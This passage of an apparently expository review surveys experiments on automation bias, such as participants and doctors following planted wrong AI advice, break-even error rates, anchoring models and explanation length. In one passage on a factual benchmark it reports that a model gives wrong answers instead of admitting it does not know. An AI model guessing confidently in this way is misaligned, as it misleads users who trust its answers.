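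The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of harm. When no money was at stake, people in Study 2 got 28% of the questions right without AI and 10% with it, so the advice replaced a correct answer on at least 18% of questions. AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

Those confidence ratings help explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time and wrong about 81% of the time, so they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.2 cents for people without AI. Both groups would have done better to decline every question, but people who felt about 74% sure had good reason to answer. Their main mistake was believing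 the AI, and they may still have been as willing to admit ignorance.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that putting money at stake would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments confirmed this. In Study 3, for example, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, the increase was much larger with AI, where the rate roughly quadrupled from a very low base.

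People relied less on the AI when money was at stake. In Study 2, they requested its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when no money was at stake. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. People with AI also gave more correct answers with money at stake in all three experiments. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so the improvement there must have come from rejecting it more often. They still did much worse than people without AI.

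The recorded advice was not quite as bad as the researchers intended, since two of the 18 answers (a white uniform and a green turtle) match answers they counted as acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11%, close to what people with AI scored when no money was at stake. Most people seem to have copied the advice, as in the puzzle experiments.

Stronger models also did much better on the same questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly when the researchers tried them in July 2026, although all three got the question about the car in *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a confident wrong answer, but they provide little evidence of how often a good assistant would give one.

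### The same advice from a person

People might treat any adviser this way. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or synthetic images. Each face came with a made-up prediction labelled as coming from either an AI or humans. Half of the predictions were wrong.

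On average, people agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct AI predictions and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones, compared with 30.2 and 16.7 for predictions labelled as human. The label made no significant difference to agreement or accuracy, which counts against the idea that people give machines special authority. These predictions were only short texts on a card, and the label may matter more when the adviser can hold a conversation.

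People in Pearson and colleagues' study gave the AI predictions modest weight and showed little ability to tell which were right. In an earlier study without guidance, people got 67% of such faces right. Someone with that accuracy who never looked at the predictions would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. The predictions added about 4 agreements when correct and 5 when wrong. These results don't support Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful and disregarding it when it was not.

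People agreed with 45% of all the wrong predictions about faces and followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, but the second figure counts only puzzles on which they had asked for help. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles with a planted error, which is close to the rate for faces. Wrong advice also lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 14 points on the puzzles and about 12 on the faces.

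Participants were poor judges of their own reliance. Those who said they had always used the guidance, whether human or AI, agreed with only 49.7 of the 80 predictions on average. Their accuracy was 62%, compared with 70% for people who said they had not used it. As in the puzzle experiments, though, people who felt surer of their answers were more often right, and this held whichever label they saw.

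### Whether people adjust to the error rate

In all these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than most people would expect. Participants who noticed may have relied on it less than they would on advice from a more accurate system.

Jones and colleagues varied the error rate directly in their chatbot experiments. In the first, students discussed five questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one they had felt very unsure about, and the chatbot always disagreed with them on it. They adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all of them.

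A chatbot's good record made students more likely to accept a later error. Among students whose chatbot had been right four times, 96% accepted its wrong answer on the fifth question, though this group had only 24 people. Across all the groups, students' confidence on that question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Students had been told in the instructions that the chatbot might be wrong and that they should think critically.

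Errors may also affect whether people use a tool at all. AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, a pattern that researchers call the jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how 577 US adults responded to this pattern. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex, depending on the group.

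Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids were slightly lower after failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) than after failures on complex ones (25 cents), but the difference was not significant.

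Bids fell as the tool failed more often, but by surprisingly little. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids dropped by only 6. People also bid far too little for the most reliable tool, which looks more like under-reliance than automation bias. Some of the underbidding may reflect ordinary caution, or doubt about their own skill, because success also depended on the instructions they wrote for the tool.

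### Error rates outside the laboratory

The harm from wrong advice and the benefit from correct advice can be combined to find the error rate at which an AI system stops helping. The advice breaks even when:

Error rate = gain from correct advice ÷ (gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice)

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. The break-even rate, the share of advice that would have to be wrong for the gains and losses to cancel out, is therefore 25.2 ÷ 39.5, or 64%. The table gives the same calculation for the other experiments that allow it.

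| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 64% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 69% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% |
| Pearson and colleagues, AI label | 67% | 76.3% | 55.3% | 44% |

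The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way at other error rates. The figures for the faces are rough because accuracy without AI was measured in different people. The rows still suggest that people who do well alone have less to gain from advice and more to lose, so the advice has to be more reliable to be worth having.

On most everyday questions, current assistants are wrong much less often than any of these rates, but they still guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model scores higher for abstaining than for giving a wrong answer. In the results announced at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

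The best models have improved a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of the questions. That means when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models do this only 4% of the time, so frequent guessing isn't inevitable.

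These are hard specialist questions, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often the model misleads an ordinary user. But even at that rate, people who behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's Study 1 would be about 20 points more accurate overall with the assistant than without it. Planted-error experiments are therefore much better evidence of what happens when an assistant is wrong than of whether people are better off without one. They may even understate the harm of each error, since the students in the GPT-4.5 experiment were most easily misled by a chatbot that had always been right until then.

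The low stakes, however, may have made people rely on the AI more than they otherwise would. People in the film experiments could win or lose at most 60 cents, and those judging faces got £5 however well they did. Small payments were enough to make people consult the AI less and reject more of its mistakes, so someone choosing a mortgage might check much more carefully. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger sums, or a threat to people's reputations, would close more of the gap.

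## Experiments with planted errors: doctors

Members of the public who follow a wrong answer often couldn't have found the right one alone. Doctors should be less likely to follow bad advice, because their training helps them recognise evidence against it. Some have also been taught how AI systems go wrong.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment with 27 radiologists, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually from the experimenters. To build trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

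| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and then even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right.

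The drops overstate the harm, because they compare incorrect suggestions with correct ones instead of with no suggestion. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right alone, correct suggestions added about 20 points and incorrect ones took away about 40.

### When experience helps

Two later experiments found a larger benefit from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program called mdbrain and once without it. The researchers chose ten scans on which the program had raised a false alarm, rather than planting errors.

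In 19 of their 30 readings of those spots without the program, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm. With the program, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

The program also helped the inexperienced radiologists most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. Some of the extra follow-up may have been self-protection, since two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the program's findings even if they doubted them.

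In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. Each case described the scans in words and included an "AI estimated" risk of cancer. Half of the estimates were wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

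The advanced trainees recognised the bad estimates. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 in right estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage trainees. Experience therefore seems to raise the chance that a check finds the error, which is d in the rule for when checking is worthwhile. Some of the early-stage trainees' errors may come from missing knowledge more than excessive trust, because even with a right estimate they put only 44% of the cancer cases in the correct BI-RADS group.

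Experience may protect less against omission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 60 mammograms in the test set, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 and wrongly flagged cancer in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The readers' median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these mammograms less when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

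This resembles the 1999 flight simulator result and shares its strength of comparing identical cases with and without the machine. One likely reason experience helped more in the aneurysm study is that a false alarm points to a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a missing alarm gives the expert nothing to inspect. With only ten readers and so many AI errors, though, the size of the drop is uncertain.

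Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, also found almost no link between intensive care doctors' years of experience and how closely they followed an AI's suggested doses. The 86 participants worked through written cases. Doctors often disagree about the right dose, and there was no agreed standard for judging the AI's suggestions, so the study is evidence of the AI's influence on doctors rather than of error.

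### Doctors trained to use AI

Training in AI is meant to help doctors judge an AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI*, ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025.

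The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 doctors and, for the other 22, inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. If so, the doctors had access to contrary evidence, as the strict definition of automation bias requires.

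| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The two outcomes overlap heavily because the leading diagnosis was worth up to 18 points in the reasoning score, while a plausible alternative or a correct supporting finding was worth only one. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the leading diagnosis two points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the errors led doctors to wrong diagnoses, but weaker evidence about the rest of their reasoning.

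The averages probably understate the effect of each error. If they cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the three with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT (NEJM Clinician), so the effect on those who read the wrong advice must have been even larger.

Wrong advice still misled trained doctors, though the training may have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether doctors without the 20 hours of training would have lost 14 points or 30. Because the trial also had no group without ChatGPT, the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, as in the mammogram experiment.

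### The same errors from a colleague

In a commentary on the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information harms reasoning, so the result may not be specific to automation. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might mislead a doctor just as badly.

A further control group could show whether the harm depends on doctors believing that the advice came from an AI. Researchers would give two groups of doctors the same recommendations with the same errors, and tell one group that they came from ChatGPT and the other that they came from an experienced colleague. If both groups did equally badly, the harm would come from bad advice in general. A third group with no advice would show how large the harm was.

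Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared AI and human advice using chest X-rays. The 265 participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the experimenters told some doctors it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

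The quality of the advice had a large effect on the doctors' accuracy, but its label made no significant difference. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't change how accurately they diagnosed. What doctors say about AI advice may therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow it.

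These results support the commentary and match Pearson and colleagues' finding that the label on a prediction about a face hardly mattered, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, in which doctors were more accurate when the advice carried the AI label. The label may matter more when all the advice is correct, but this is only a guess because the two experiments used different participants.

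Neither experiment let doctors question the adviser. Outside medicine, Jones and colleagues found that people relied more on chatbots than on human advisers in conversation, so there is still a strong case for repeating Qazi's trial with the advice labelled as human. Nagendran and colleagues found that an AI's doses significantly influenced prescriptions while other doctors' doses did not, but the two sets of doses were different, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

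The timing of the advice might matter even if the label does not. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. Software can show them its answer first, and they may then look mainly for evidence that confirms it.

### Correct advice that doctors reject

Doctors also hold on to wrong diagnoses when the AI is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 doctors who judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The doctors judged the videos with and without Verit-AI, a real system whose errors were not planted.

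The researchers counted 1,034 pairs of diagnoses, each with one made using the AI and one made without it. The AI was right in 880 of the pairs, or 85%. If we treat the diagnosis without the AI as the doctor's first answer, we can use the counts to work out how often doctors switched when they disagreed with the AI.

| Doctors | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
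| 4 experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| All | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 36% and relative self-reliance 71%. These add up to 107%, barely more than the 100% expected if people switched indiscriminately. The experts showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong, but four people and 18 cases of wrong advice are too few to be sure.

Because the AI was usually right, reluctance to follow it caused far more errors than over-reliance did. Doctors kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 154 times and gave up a correct one for wrong advice 20 times. Their accuracy was 69% without the AI and 74% with it, while copying it every time would have given 85%. When the researchers asked doctors why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

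Doctors abandoned 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses, or about 4%, not the 9% stated in the abstract. The 9% is 11 of the 122 changes that doctors made in either direction, and in all 11 the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis.

The steadiness of the AI's marking on the screen was a possible clue to whether the AI was right. The marking stayed on continuously for more than three seconds in 82% of changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 38% of changes from right to wrong. Doctors might have used the advice better if they had treated a flickering marking as a warning.

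Doctors can also gain little from a language model that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez, doctors scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or written prompts that didn't produce them.

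### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a more realistic setting, a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation, and then chose again.

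The researchers had invented the recommendations. The first of the six was always safe, and two of the others were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. After each one, the doctors said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the abstract also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion.

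These doctors were much better at telling good advice from bad than the ones who examined the gullet videos. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could compare the advice with them. But an extreme dose is also easier to spot than an ambiguous patch of tissue, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Doctors may reject a dangerous dose and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, which measures how far a person's answer shifts towards a recommendation, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. Doctors changed their doses of the blood-pressure drug by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, though they changed their fluid doses less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors who moved most towards an unsafe dose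 tended to ask for a second opinion.

Junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. With those requests counted, juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Being able to ask a senior colleague may make up for a lack of experience, at least if that colleague then catches the error.

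Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that they rejected unsafe advice without much further checking. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then gave scripted arguments for letting the recommendation go ahead, which persuaded only two doctors, both junior, to stop blocking it.

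### From test cases to clinics

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in most clinical systems. The advice was wrong in a quarter of Gaube and colleagues' cases, a third of the intensive care cases and half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues altered. If the radiologists in the mammogram experiment behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, the very experienced ones would get about 80% of ratings right and the inexperienced ones about 77%, a gap of 4 points. With 30% wrong suggestions, the gap is about 10 points. However, the radiologists might accept more of a reliable system's errors, as the students in the GPT-4.5 experiment did when their chatbot had a good record.

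A real system's errors also tend to fall on difficult cases. In the Barrett's study, doctors working without AI were right on 73% of the cases the AI got right, but only 45% of the cases it got wrong. Its wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 10 points, and its correct advice raised it by about 9. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in about 47% of cases before it stopped helping on average. It was wrong in 15%, so doctors were better off with it even though they used it poorly.

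Written cases give doctors all the relevant findings, whereas in a clinic they have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A wrong suggestion might lead a doctor to stop looking before finding the evidence against it, which experiments with written cases can't detect. But clinics also have safeguards that the experiments lack, such as second readers, later test results and patients who come back when they don't improve. Doctors may also be more careful when a real patient could be hurt.

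The simulated ward was closer to practice, but it had no competing emergencies, and intensive care doctors don't usually set hourly doses themselves. Trials with real patients avoid these problems and measure the net effect of AI support. In a Swedish screening trial, radiologists detected more cancers with it. But the higher detection rate doesn't show how often they followed wrong advice, or how many more cancers they could have found by using the AI better.

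## Experiments on single shortcuts: anchoring, fluency and agreement with prior belief

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion may have stayed too close to the first answer she saw, trusted a long and confident explanation, or accepted advice that matched what she already believed. Because the error looks the same in each case, experimenters who want to know which shortcut is responsible have to change only the cue that shortcut depends on, such as the length of an explanation, while keeping the advice equally good. They can then attribute any change in how much people rely on the advice to that cue.

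### Anchoring on a prediction

In an early demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people's estimates moved towards a number that had nothing to do with the question. AI advice is usually relevant to the question, so moving towards it can be sensible. The movement counts as anchoring only if it goes further than the advice justifies.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, built an early mathematical model of this. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine pieces of evidence, and adds three exponents. For a yes-or-no question:

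Final odds = (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each term measures how strongly that source favours "yes". For a perfectly rational person, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the person gives the advice too much weight. Confirmation bias means γ is above 1, so the person gives too much weight to what they already believed.

Suppose a teacher starts with even odds that a student will pass a course. The student's record favours a pass by 3 to 1. An AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a fail, which favours a fail by 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. A rational teacher divides 3 by 2.33 and gets odds of 1.29, a 56% chance of a pass. If her β is 2, she divides 3 by 2.33 squared and gets odds of 0.55, a 36% chance, so she predicts a fail.

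Now suppose her β is 1 but she believes that the AI is right 85% of the time. She divides the odds of 3 by 85/15, which gives a 35% chance of a pass. Her answer is almost the same, although she has weighed the advice correctly given what she believes. We therefore can't tell from how often people agree with an AI whether they are anchoring or have a mistaken belief about its accuracy.

Rastogi and colleagues told participants that their AI was 85% accurate, but it was right on only about 67% of new cases, which is a problem for the experiments. In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether real students had passed or failed, with help from a simple statistical model. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction shown from the start. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, choosing cases where participants should have had good reason to disagree.

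People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from an anchor. But reading ten facts about a student also takes time, so people might have improved just as much with no anchor. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone in it worked with the AI.

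The second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without AI. The AI used only seven of the ten facts, so people had information that it lacked. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds got 61.8% of cases right, while people who had the same time but saw the AI's prediction got 37.5% right. Seeing the wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, even though people had plenty of time to think.

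Another group had the same time limits but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and got 43.8% of these cases right. No group saw the confidence without the adjusted time limits, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI.

### How far experts move towards a number

Numerical estimates give a finer measure of anchoring, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller analysis of the experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated percentages of tumour cells. The experts judged 20 tissue images alone and, two weeks later, with AI. The AI was a real image-recognition system that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, the experts had a 10-second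 countdown for half of the images.

The average error in the experts' estimates fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The 7% rate of automation bias is based instead on whether an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. Experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times and a wrong judgement for correct advice 29 times, so by this measure following the AI did slightly more harm than good.

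The 7% is also a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among cases where an expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

To measure the pull of the advice, Rosbach and colleagues treated each final estimate as a weighted average and calculated the weights that fitted the data best:

Final estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

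If an expert gave two images the same first estimate but the AI's figure was 10 points higher for one, the expert's final estimate for that image would be about 4.4 points higher. Unlike the weight of advice, this method still works when the AI's figure equals the expert's first estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but a weight of 0.44 isn't obviously too high, because someone combining two independent and equally accurate estimates should give each a weight of a half. The experts gave the AI's figure less weight, though still some, when it was less accurate than their own, which suggests that they had some sense of when to discount it.

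The weight of 0.44 may also exaggerate the AI's influence. The experts assessed each image twice, and their second estimates would tend to be close to the AI's figure even if they ignored it, because both depend on how many tumour cells there are. Nobody made the second estimate without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the weight, or how many of the 38 reversals, would have appeared anyway. An expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later and cross the threshold unaided.

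Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts switched from right to wrong 19 times in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

A stronger pull towards the AI's figure can make errors larger without making them more frequent, because an estimate that crosses the threshold counts as one error however far past it lands. If a sample contains 15% tumour cells, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 60%, then moving 41% of the way to the AI's figure gives an estimate of about 36%, and moving 48% of the way gives about 39%. Each estimate counts as one error, but the second is further from the true value.

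This explains only part of the difference. Moving an extra 7% of the way adds at most 7 points, even if the expert and the AI are 100 points apart, but the observed gap was 8.4. Much of the gap may be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, but their confidence may have come from agreeing with the AI.

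### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with an explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer being right.

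To measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

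People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5, their ratings differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected a model's usual performance would look overconfident on such a set.

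The test of length avoids this problem, because each question appeared with explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version had no explanation and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

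Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. But the long explanations also contained more reasons, which a careful reader could find persuasive. Padding an explanation with words that add nothing would show whether length alone has the effect.

Participants also had little chance of spotting the errors. Those who used GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% for the model alone. When people rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Because they lacked the knowledge to find contrary evidence, their overconfidence isn't automation bias in the strict sense.

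Length also differs from fluency, since nine words are usually easier to read than 115. If ease of reading were the main influence, people should have been most confident in the shortest answers. A proper test would give people the same facts and reasons in an easy-to-read version and a hard-to-read one.

### Rhetorical style

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of advice. The 98 participants judged whether 40 factual claims were true, rated their confidence, and could then ask for advice before giving a final answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a language model. One style gave the key fact plainly, and another built up to it step by step. Others used probing questions, left out the crucial detail, or surrounded the facts with absurdities. The absurd advice, for instance, described the noble gases as "generous"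 and known for their mild nature in society.

Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Step-by-step reasoning raised it by about 22 points, and even the absurd style raised it by about 18, probably because people could still pick out the correct facts. Probing questions did not improve accuracy, although people spent 18 seconds longer on those claims than on claims with the plain fact.

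Confidence rose with every style, including the probing questions. Advice can therefore make people surer without making them more accurate. However, no participants reconsidered a claim without advice, so a second look may account for some of the rise. Participants' favorite style, which added loosely related context, was one of the less helpful ones, and its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant.

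These comparisons are exploratory. Each style came with its own five claims, so a style could do well because its claims were easier to correct. The styles differed in content as well as wording. When advice omits the fact that settles a question, its effect isn't due to style alone.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice because it agrees with what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied this in the Netherlands using predictions of teachers' performance. They use "selective adherence" to mean following algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

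In their first study, 605 people saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence about a teacher. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second, so the researchers found no automation bias.

The second study, with 904 people, replicated this result and varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

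The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and researchers would have to repeat the study at another time to tell which explanation is right.

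"No automation bias" here means only that people gave an algorithm no more authority than a human expert, which matches the results for synthetic faces and chest X-rays. Someone who wrongly defers to both would show no bias on this measure, so the result doesn't show that people rejected predictions that contradicted the evidence.

The stereotype may also have affected how people judged the teachers more than how they used the advice. In the model by Rastogi and colleagues, a person who expects minority teachers to do badly starts with different prior odds, so she will accept negative predictions about them more often even if she gives every prediction the same weight. To show that the stereotype changes how much weight people give the advice, researchers would need to know how people judge the same teachers without a prediction.

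### Displayed confidence

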